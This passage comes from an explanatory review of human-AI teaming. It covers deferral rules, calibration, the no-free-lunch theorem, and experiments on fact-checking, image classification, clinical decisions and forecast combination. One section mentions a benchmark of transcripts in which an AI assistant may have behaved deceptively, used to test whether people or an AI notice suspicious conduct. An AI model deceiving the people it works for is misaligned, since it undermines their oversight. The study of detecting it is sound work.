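Lowering the threshold makes the problem worse, and raising it far enough to catch these errors would also send people a huge number of right answers. To find confident errors, a team has to check some of the AI's confident answers at random or use another signal, such as the type of case. In the deception tasks, Shi and colleagues tried a router that chose between human and AI based on the question's content. Compared with a router based on the AI's consistency, it caught more of the cases where the human should correct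 the AI, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Using the human's confidence as well as the AI's does not guarantee that a team will avoid these losses. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a theorem about yes-or-no questions on which all errors count equally. Two or more calibrated partners each give a probability that the answer is "yes," and a fixed rule with no randomness turns these probabilities into a single answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same partner, there is some set of cases on which it is less accurate than every partner.

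An invented example with two hospitals shows how this can happen. Each hospital has 200 cases, and the human and the AI give the same probabilities in both:

| Cases | AI's answer | Human's answer | "Yes" is right at Hospital A | "Yes" is right at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Yes (90% sure) | Yes (90% sure) | 90 | 80 |
| 10 | Yes (90% sure) | No (60% sure) | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | No (60% sure) | Yes (90% sure) | 0 | 10 |
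| 90 | No (60% sure) | No (60% sure) | 40 | 30 |

At both hospitals, the human and the AI are calibrated, and each gets 150 of the 200 cases right. Suppose the AI keeps the cases where it is 90% sure and defers the rest to the human. The team then gets 160 right at Hospital B, more than either partner alone, but only 140 at Hospital A, fewer than either alone. Following whichever partner is more confident or averaging their probabilities gives the same totals.

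Hospital A could also get 160 right by answering "no" whenever the human and the AI disagree. At Hospital B, that rule would get only 140 right. A hospital can't tell from the stated probabilities which rule to use. It has to know which answers were right when the two disagreed.

The general proof starts from the fact that if a rule doesn't always follow a given partner, it must sometimes contradict that partner. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases in which the contradiction is a mistake, with other cases added to keep everyone calibrated. On this set, the rule does worse than the partner it contradicted and no better than the others. They build one such set for each partner and merge the sets in equal proportions. On the merged set, the rule does worse than every partner.

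The one exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated partner who is 100% certain is always right, even when the other partner disagrees. A team that follows one partner by default and lets the other override only when completely certain will never do worse than the default partner. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that figure is an average over all cases at that confidence, and accuracy may be far lower in the cases where the other partner disagrees. At Hospital A, the AI's "yes" answers at 90% confidence are wrong in all 10 cases that the human disputes. The exception may be hard to use in practice, since a person who claims to be certain but is wrong one time in fifty is not calibrated.

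The theorem rules out a guarantee, but teams can still gain from working together. It doesn't establish how common places like Hospital A are, and many teams may do well with a simple threshold. Peng and colleagues also leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers. The result can fail under other measures of error. With the squared error of a probability, for example, averaging the partners' probabilities never does worse than the least accurate partner.

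One remedy is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for cases where the person is sure and cases where they are not. This builds on *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), which argues that AI confidence is more useful when it is aligned with the person's own. At Hospital A, this would change the AI's 90% chance of "yes" to 0% where the human leans toward "no." *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing an online card game with AI advice. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and recalibrating the AI to the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the decisions.

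### Cases that both partners have answered

The theorem does not apply to learning to defer, because that method uses features of each case and past data on both the human and the AI. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the method works only if the deferral rule can distinguish the cases where the human is better from those where the AI is better.

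Even if a system perfectly estimates the human's accuracy on each kind of case, it can miss a gain from deferring when the human has information it lacks. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on a group of patients it cannot tell apart. A physician is right on 95% of those whose history contains a useful clue and on 55% of the rest. If half the patients have such a clue, the physician's average is 75%, so the system should decide all of these cases itself. But if it could tell which patients had the clue, deferring only those cases to the physician would raise accuracy on the group from 80% to 87.5%.

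A rule detailed enough to track an expert's strengths need not make the expert unnecessary if the expert has information the system lacks, although Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that it might. A system may correctly estimate that a physician is right about 95% of a certain kind of patient without being able to predict what the physician would say about any of them.

To know whether deferral helps, a team therefore needs a sample of cases that the human and the AI have answered independently, along with the right answers. The sample can be small if the human's lead is large. With 100 of the cases at 60% confidence, the clinic would estimate Anna's lead at 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12. At 82% confidence, where she is 2 points behind, it would need about 3,000 cases to be reasonably sure that she is behind at all. But if the clinic mistakenly deferred all of its 300 cases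 at that level, it would lose only 6 right answers.

The sample should include cases where the AI is confident, and the team should keep collecting such cases after deferral begins. Otherwise, people will answer only the cases the rule sends them, and the team will have no new evidence about the errors the rule misses.

The sample also goes out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an expert whose accuracy declines over the morning and recovers after lunch and a walk, and its deferral rule takes the time of day or the expert's current state as an input. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds that workload can change experts' accuracy and availability. Updating the AI also changes which cases fall below the threshold, and Anna may not be 80% accurate on the new set.

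The mix of cases can change as well. Agarwal and colleagues note that developers can keep an AI calibrated through slow changes by comparing its recent predictions with the right answers. But this comparison doesn't measure the human's accuracy. If the clinic starts seeing more children, whose lesions Anna knows less well, the AI could stay perfectly calibrated while deferring to her starts to lower the team's accuracy.

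## Experiments that sent uncertain cases to less accurate people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI answer the same 1,918 fact-checking cases independently. The AI was more accurate overall, but people did better on the cases where it was least confident.

### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

Each case was a sentence from an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave a real user in late 2023 or early 2024. The task was to decide whether the sentence was accurate. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

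The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to break a sentence into claims, search the web, quote the most relevant passages and reason from them to a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of about 0.61.

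The 475 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. They could search the web but did not see the AI's work. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. The share deferred times the people's lead gives the gain:

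280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

Adding this to the AI's 87.7% gives 89.3%, which is the accuracy they report for the team. The totals also show how each partner did on the sentences that the AI kept:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right | Change in right answers if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | +30 |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% | −166 |

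People also found the AI's uncertain sentences harder, but their accuracy dropped by only 11 points, while the AI's dropped by 32.

The gain was expensive because the 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings. At the participants' average pace of 25 an hour, that is about two hours of paid work for each of the 30 extra right answers. Using one rater per sentence would cost less, but the gain would be smaller. In a later round, individuals working unaided got 67.3% of these sentences right, which by the same formula would add 1.0 point instead of 1.6.

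The gain may also be somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues had no separate training set, so they chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This favors thresholds where the AI happened to do badly or people happened to do well. But every threshold in a range below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with ratings from a later wave. That wave reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so a full test of the threshold would need new sentences.

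### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tried to help people with the uncertain sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. This could easily have lowered people's accuracy, because the AI was less accurate than they were on these sentences. The researchers tested ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Another saw only the AI's search results, and another saw those results with the passages the AI had chosen to quote. The last group saw two arguments written by the AI, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate.

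Only the search results with quotations made people significantly more accurate than no help. The table compares that group with the unaided group and with one that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict:

| What people saw | Right on all 280 | Right where the AI's verdict was right | Right where the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
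| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) People who saw the reasoning and verdict moved toward the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their losses on the sentences it got wrong cancelled most of their gains on the sentences it got right. People who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion. A quotation can be useful even if the AI misreads it. For example, the AI might quote a page that gives the years a bridge was begun and opened, confuse the two, and reject a true sentence about the opening. Someone who sees only the quotation can still judge the sentence correctly.

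Neither of the other two kinds of help changed accuracy significantly compared with no help. People scored 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the opposing write-ups. The write-ups were long, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

The evidence for quotations is not strong either. The comparison between quotations and no help had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons between a kind of help and no help. If none of the nine kinds worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. When the researchers offered to double people's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

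In a further round, 264 people saw the search results and quotations, which was enough people for a majority vote on each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the team reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% in the first round. However, the further round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so the 2-point improvement combines the effects of evidence and practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

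A later wave separated the effect of practice from the effect of help by comparing practiced raters with and without help. Unaided individuals now got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Deferring to their majority vote gave the team an accuracy of 90.3%, and showing them the evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Practice alone may account for about half of the earlier improvement. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An organization that tests an assistant on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

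### Nine kinds of question

Fact-checking was a favorable case. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues tested deferral on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions included web research, comprehension of long stories, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Three sources contained transcripts of conversations or tasks in which an AI assistant might have been deceptive, and the question was whether its behavior was suspicious.

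GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's answer. The human answer was the majority vote of three people from a pool of 420 Prolific participants. The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. Of the rest, they used 634 questions to set the thresholds and 952 to measure the results. Using separate questions for the two steps avoids the weakness in the fact-checking study.

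On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. The best deferral rules reached 69.3%, or four more right answers than the AI alone. Three of the four came from the web research questions, which most resemble fact-checking, and one came from graduate-level science. These rules used people's confidence as well as the AI's, while a simple threshold on the AI's confidence reached 69.2%. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

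People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing between their answers could give at most 77.8% accuracy. People were right on about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 60% of those it got right. If human and AI errors had been uncorrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of the questions. Some of the correlation may come from the instructions, which let participants use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

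The deferral rules found very few of the questions that only people answered correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the AI's confidence, which they say was too similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception transcripts, confidence was indeed no better than chance at telling the two apart. But across the whole benchmark it separated them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. Much of the problem was that people did badly on the same questions as the AI.

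The 122 test questions that the researchers selected for low AI confidence show this clearly:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| People wrong | 22 | 57 | 79 |
| Total | 46 | 76 | 122 |

Deferring all 122 questions to the people's majority vote would have corrected 19 errors and introduced 22. The AI's low confidence identified these questions as difficult, but didn't distinguish those where deferring would help from those where it would hurt. If only the people were right on 8.9% of the test questions, about 66 more such questions were among those where the AI was more confident. Raising the confidence threshold to include them would have meant deferring hundreds of questions that the AI usually got right.

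The type of question might be a better guide to when the AI should defer. In the web research set, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI did better when the answer required several linked facts. In one set of deception transcripts, people tended to notice social manipulation and the AI tended to notice technical threats. Xu and colleagues suggest using such patterns to decide when to defer, but they found the patterns by reading the errors afterward and have not tested whether a rule based on them would work on new questions.

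### Two attempts to help people on hard questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the AI was uncertain about. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised individual accuracy on the 122 questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of that improvement was on questions the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant, and 61% of their answers followed one of the AI's suggestions. By majority vote, people with this help got 47 of the 122 questions right, so deferring all of them to people would have added one right answer to the AI's 46.

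The other method split each question into smaller tasks, about nine on average. The AI answered the ones it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results into a final answer. The effect depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Unaided people right | Right with smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
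| Very hard academic questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Deception transcripts | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Splitting questions into smaller tasks worked well for web research because people could look up each missing fact separately. People contributed almost nothing to the improvement on long stories, since the AI handled 99.5% of the smaller tasks itself. On the deception transcripts, the AI wrote tasks about the topic of the conversation but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so the final answer never addressed the question. Overall, the method got fewer of the 122 questions right than unaided people did.

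Combining either kind of help with deferral rules did not improve on deferral to unaided people. The best results on all 952 questions were 69.3% with two suggested answers and 69.2% with smaller tasks.

### Who should hand over the case?

In these experiments a rule decided which cases went to people. People could instead decide which cases to give to the AI, but they seem to be bad at it. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in experiments with 902 participants. The task was to match a photograph to one of ten categories, such as breeds of dog. The AI was an image classifier that was more accurate than people and scored how likely each category was to be right.

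Fügener and colleagues also report in the published version of the study that the team beat the AI alone when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI. Delegation by the AI helped even when the participants did poorly on the task.

Participants delegated poorly because they were bad at judging which of their own answers were right, not because they distrusted the AI. Fügener and colleagues call this ability *metaknowledge*. They taught some participants to answer when certain and delegate when uncertain. Those participants followed the rule diligently, but their results improved only slightly because they still misjudged which of their answers were right.

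An example with invented numbers shows how much metaknowledge matters. Suppose a person would get 65 of 100 images right and the AI would get 78, including 18 of the 35 that the person gets wrong. If the person could delegate exactly those 35, the team would get 65 + 18 = 83 right. Suppose instead that the person feels certain about 70 images but is right on only 55 of them. They delegate the other 30, and the AI gets 20 of those right. The team then gets 75 right, more than the person alone but fewer than the AI alone.

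People may do better if they decide in advance where to trust the AI. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to do this for an AI that detects abusive comments. The workers searched comments by keyword, looked at how the AI classified the matches, and chose keywords for which it seemed reliable. The AI then acted only on comments containing those words.

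When the AI had learned from comments in the same online community, this approach was more precise than either the AI or keyword rules alone, meaning that a larger share of the comments it flagged were abusive. When the AI had learned from different data, the workers' choices improved its precision, but not above that of keyword rules alone. These results don't measure overall accuracy, because precision ignores the abusive comments that a system misses. They suggest that people can learn something useful about the AI's strengths when they can inspect many of its answers together, even if they judge their own answers poorly one at a time.

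In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) measured how accurately people check facts when shown an AI's probability. They used these measurements to predict how well five policies for dividing the work would perform, then tested all five. They planned the test for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each information condition.

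Under two of the policies, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, with or without seeing its probability. Under the other three, people decided every case and saw the AI's exact probability, one of three approximate probabilities, or nothing from the AI. All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and showed people its probability on the rest. This policy significantly outperformed full automation, but once the AI was deciding the confident cases, showing people its probability on the others made no detectable difference. When an AI is unsure whether a statement is true, its probability gives people little information. Jain and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's verdict and confidence on sentences it was uncertain about.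 In both studies, most of the benefit came from choosing the right cases to defer.

Agarwal and colleagues also found a reason not to send people the cases where the AI is confident. In those cases, people put in less effort, and they gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

People in these experiments answered on their own, and the researchers later calculated that a deferral rule would have given team results of 89.3% in fact-checking and 69.3% on the mixed questions. In practice, people may know they are receiving a case because the AI was unsure, and this can change how they answer.

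*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested sending an AI's uncertain cases to people, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these photographs contain no animals because wind or heat set off the camera. The AI correctly judged whether an animal was present 97.2% of the time, and individual volunteers did so 96.1% of the time. The accuracy ceiling was 99.4%.

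The researchers chose a rule that deferred about 1% of images to people, which they estimated would reduce human work from about 302 hours a month to 3. Most of the AI's errors were on images it kept. It was right on 57.7% of the deferred images, so even people who never made a mistake could add only about 0.4 percentage points (0.01 × 42.3) to overall accuracy.

Next, 198 people each judged 80 deferred images. For each image, they saw a message that the AI had deferred, its prediction, both, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but they did not test this explanation.

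Showing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. On images the AI got wrong, people were 41.9% accurate when they saw only its prediction, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Without help, people did no better than chance on these images, so their correct answers were largely lucky guesses.

The AI scored 50% on the images in this experiment because the researchers chose equal numbers of its right and wrong answers. People's lead of 8 to 12 points would be smaller in real use. Without seeing the AI's prediction, they were right on about 66% of the images it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. At those rates, they would be right on about 60% of the actual mix of deferred images, about 2 points ahead of the AI. Deferring 1% of all images to them would add about 0.02 points to the team's accuracy.

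Three members of the team later worked on CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a method for diagnostic AI in medical imaging to defer to clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues presented it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It applied the same principle to human partners with years of training, but clinicians may respond to deferral in ways that records of their past decisions do not predict.

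Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and decided which of these conditions to treat. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition, but for one group of clinicians it replaced some predictions with a message that it was deferring to them.

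This deferral rule was far better than any real one, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with enough right ones to make up 11% of those withheld. The results for these decisions were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
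| Clinicians shown the AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Clinicians told that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that deferral did not mean this. The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the deferred conditions.

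That would help explain why deferral had a different effect here than in the Serengeti experiment. An AI that defers a whole photograph gives no hint about what is in it. But when an AI rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a clinician may diagnose only pneumonia. The order of the cases could also have contributed, because clinicians always did the cases without AI first and may have become less careful later.

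When the AI deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among the 78 who had. People may learn from experience what deferral means, although the experienced clinicians tended to be older and were more often physicians. A hospital can't assume that its staff will be as accurate on deferred cases as they were before it introduced the AI, so it should measure their accuracy when they see the deferral message.

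For the experiments that measured both the AI and people on a full set of cases, the table below shows how accurate each was alone, the share of cases deferred, and the gain from deferring. For the Serengeti images, the gain is an upper limit that assumes people answered every deferred case correctly.

| Experiment | AI alone | People alone | Share deferred | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
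| Fact-checking, first round (Jain and colleagues) | 87.7% | 80.6% | 14.6% | 1.6 points |
| Fact-checking, practiced raters (Jain and colleagues) | 87.7% | 85.8% | 14.6% | 2.6 points |
| Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | 68.9% | 49.9% | about 1–7% | 0.4 points |
| Serengeti images (Bondi and colleagues) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1% | at most 0.4 points |

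## Combining both judgments instead of choosing one

When an AI defers a patient to a doctor, the doctor's diagnosis replaces the AI's, even if the AI had good reason to rule it out. A formula can instead combine the two judgments, but whether it is more accurate than the better of the two alone depends on how much information the AI and the doctor each report.

### Two bare answers are not enough

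Suppose a human and an AI answer yes-or-no questions without stating their confidence, and a fixed rule combines each pair of answers into one. The rule can depend on who gave each answer, but not on whether it was "yes" or "no." A choice is needed only when the two disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. More often it is the partner who is more accurate overall, because the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from questions that only one of them gets right. The best fixed rule therefore always uses the more accurate partner's answer, and the team does no better than that partner alone.

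In the four-cell example, where the AI is 90% accurate and the human 80%, the two disagree on 200 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right on 150 of those and the human on 50, so always siding with the human costs 100 right answers. A lower error correlation doesn't help. If the human were right on all 100 of the AI's errors, the accuracy ceiling would be 100%, but the two would then disagree on 300 cases and the AI would be right on 200 of them. Siding with the human would still cost 100. (A rule could also reverse the answers on which the two agree, but that helps only if their accuracies add up to less than 100%.)

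Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general condition for a human-AI team to beat both partners on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI is better on average and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree. The team then beats both partners exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements that the team settles in the human's favor. So the team needs some way to identify disagreements in which the AI is more likely to be wrong than right.

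Sometimes the answers themselves are enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI is right about 90% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones, the human is right about 80% of each, and their errors are independent within each group:

| AI's answer | Human's answer | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill | 72 | 18 |
| Ill | Healthy | 18 | 72 |
| Healthy | Ill | 8 | 162 |
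| Healthy | Healthy | 2 | 648 |

When only the AI's answer is "ill," the human is right in 72 of 90 cases, because most patients are healthy and many of the AI's positive answers are false alarms. A team that diagnoses the disease only when both answers are "ill" gets 954 cases right, compared with 900 for the AI alone. But it misses 28 ill patients instead of 10, and that harm could easily outweigh the gain in accuracy. Campagner and colleagues also consider the opposite rule, which accepts a positive answer from either partner and suits common conditions.

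Adding more members can also help. Suppose a second person, also right 80% of the time, joins the group, and all three members make errors independently. A majority vote overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. This corrects the AI in 6.4% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) and overturns a correct answer in 3.6% (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2), so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. If each person were right only 70% of the time, the vote would lower accuracy to 86.8%. With two equally accurate people, the vote improves on this AI only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

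### What the AI's probabilities add

A team can also use the AI's confidence to decide when the human's answer should override the AI's. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a method, developed by Kerrigan and others, that combines the AI's probabilities with a human's answer, without needing the human's confidence. It uses past cases to estimate how often the human gives each answer for each correct answer, and assumes that the human's answers are independent of the AI's once the correct answer is known.

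If the AI assigns "yes" a 60% probability and a human who is right 80% of the time says "no," the method compares 0.6 × 0.2 for "yes" with 0.4 × 0.8 for "no," which makes "no" 73% likely. If the AI assigns "yes" 90%, "yes" remains 69% likely. When the two disagree, the method chooses the human's answer if the AI's confidence is below 80%. Deferring to the human on all cases below 80% gives the same final answers, so for yes-or-no questions and a human who is equally accurate on every case, combining the judgments only adds work.

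When there are more than two possible answers, combining both judgments can produce an answer that neither partner chose. Suppose an AI assigns 45% to flu, 40% to a cold and 15% to an allergy, and a nurse says "allergy." In past records, the nurse said "allergy" for 60% of allergies, 35% of colds and 5% of flu cases. Multiplying the AI's probability for each condition by the nurse's rate for that condition, then rescaling to total 100%, gives 55% for a cold, 36% for an allergy and 9% for flu. The team therefore answers "cold," which deferral could not have done, so the accuracy ceiling for deferral doesn't apply here.

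### Averaging numerical forecasts

Numbers are easier to combine than bare answers because errors in opposite directions cancel. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out how much weight to give each of two forecasts so that the combined error varies as little as possible. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that, with those weights, the combination is never worse than the better forecast alone.

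Suppose neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the stronger forecaster's errors, t the larger spread of the weaker one's, and r the correlation between their errors. If the weaker forecaster gets weight w, the combined error has variance

(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

Starting from w = 0, a small increase in w changes the variance at a rate of 2s(rt − s). Giving the weaker forecaster some weight therefore reduces the error only if rt is less than s, or

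r < s / t

The weaker forecaster should get positive weight only if the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is below the ratio of the stronger forecaster's error standard deviation to the weaker's. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the best weights for any number of forecasts. For two, the weaker forecaster's weight is (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst), where s and t are the standard deviations of the stronger and weaker forecasters' errors, and r is the correlation between those errors.

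Suppose an AI's errors on house prices have a spread of $10,000 and an estate agent's have a spread of $20,000, so the ratio is 0.5:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the agent | Spread of combined errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $8,900 |
| 0.4 | 6% | $9,900 |
| 0.5 | 0% | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | −33% | $8,900 |

At a correlation of 0.4, when the AI is $10,000 too high, the agent is on average $8,000 too high. The agent is slightly closer to the truth on those houses, so moving the AI's estimate a little toward the agent's helps. At a correlation of 0.8, the agent is on average $16,000 too high. The best combination then moves the AI's estimate away from the agent's, because the agent tends to err in the same direction by a larger amount. A less accurate forecaster can therefore be informative even when its estimate should get a negative weight.

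*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) expresses a similar condition geometrically. Across a set of cases, the human's disagreements with the AI must on balance point in the opposite direction from the AI's errors. A weighted average can remove only the part of the AI's error that lies along those disagreements. If the AI overprices two houses and the human disagrees about only one of them, no weight on the human's estimates will correct the other price.

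In practice, errors usually overlap. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) notes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly. People also have to estimate the weights from past cases, and with few cases the estimates can be so poor that a simple average is more accurate. But a simple average can be less accurate than the stronger forecaster alone when the other is much weaker. If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging the AI's and the agent's estimates equally would give an error spread of about $11,200, worse than the AI alone. With uncorrelated errors, an equal average is more accurate than the stronger forecaster only if the weaker one's error spread is less than 1.73 times as large. At a correlation of 0.4, that limit falls to 1.38 times.

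### Combining confidence in classification

Classification has a similar turning point if both partners report how strongly they favor each answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, model each partner as giving every possible answer a noisy score. A partner's ability is how high its score for the right answer tends to be, relative to the noise. In a simplified version of the model, both partners have the same amount of noise, which can be set to 1. If S is the stronger partner's ability, W the weaker's and r the correlation between their scores, the best combination acts like a single partner with ability T, where

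T² = (S² + W² − 2rSW) / (1 − r²)

Rearranging this shows what the weaker partner contributes:

T² = S² + (W − rS)² / (1 − r²)

When the correlation r equals W / S, the ratio of the two abilities, the second term is zero and the weaker partner adds nothing. The team becomes more accurate as the correlation moves away from this ratio in either direction. Above the ratio, this happens because the weaker partner's scores help to cancel noise that the two share, as in the last row of the house-price table.

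In the model, a human with ability 1 answers 76.0% of two-choice questions correctly, and an AI with ability 2 answers 92.1% correctly. If their scores are uncorrelated, T² is 5 and the team is 94.3% accurate, a gain of 2.2 percentage points over the AI alone. At a correlation of 0.4, T² is 4.05 and the team is 92.3% accurate, so the gain shrinks to about 0.1 points, and at a correlation of 0.5 it disappears. These figures are for a team that has both partners' full scores and knows the ideal weights, so a real team would gain less.

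A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for the task Steyvers and colleagues studied. They distorted pictures to make them harder to classify, then had 145 people and five image classifiers sort them into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two classifiers.

Their test of complementarity was stricter than the one used so far, because a human and a classifier together had to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of classifiers, not just each partner alone. In the example above, adding a second AI with ability 2, correlated at 0.7 with the first, would raise accuracy to 93.7%, more than adding the human does at a correlation of 0.4. Mixed pairs passed this test only when the humans and classifiers were about equally accurate. The test matters to an organization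 that can add either a person or a second AI, but a mixed pair that fails it can still be more accurate than a single AI.

The experiment also showed how much accuracy a team loses by ignoring confidence and each partner's typical mistakes. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the classifiers gave a probability for every category. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were 74.8% accurate when the combination used both partners' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes. They were 63.6% accurate when it used only their answers, without corrections. On the least distorted pictures, the figures were 93.3% and 89.5%.

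### When a weighted average cannot help

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a fixed weight on the human can never produce complementarity. This is compatible with Bates and Granger's result, in which the best weight is fixed, because the two results average different things. Donahue and colleagues average the partners' losses on each type of case. They assume that if the human is typically off by 10 on some type of case and the AI by 6, the team will be off by something between 6 and 10. Their model therefore leaves out cases where the partners' errors cancel. It fits a team that uses one partner's answer or the other's, including a team that chooses between them at random with fixed odds.

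In such a team, the weight on the human has to vary with the type of case, and neither partner can be better on every type. The gain over the AI is

gain = average of (weight on the human × (AI's loss − human's loss))

Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease, where the loss is the number of grades by which they are off. There are two equally common types of patient. The doctors put 25% of the weight on themselves for the first type and 75% for the second:

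| | Doctors | Algorithm | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| First example, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| First example, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Second example, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second example, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Second example, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

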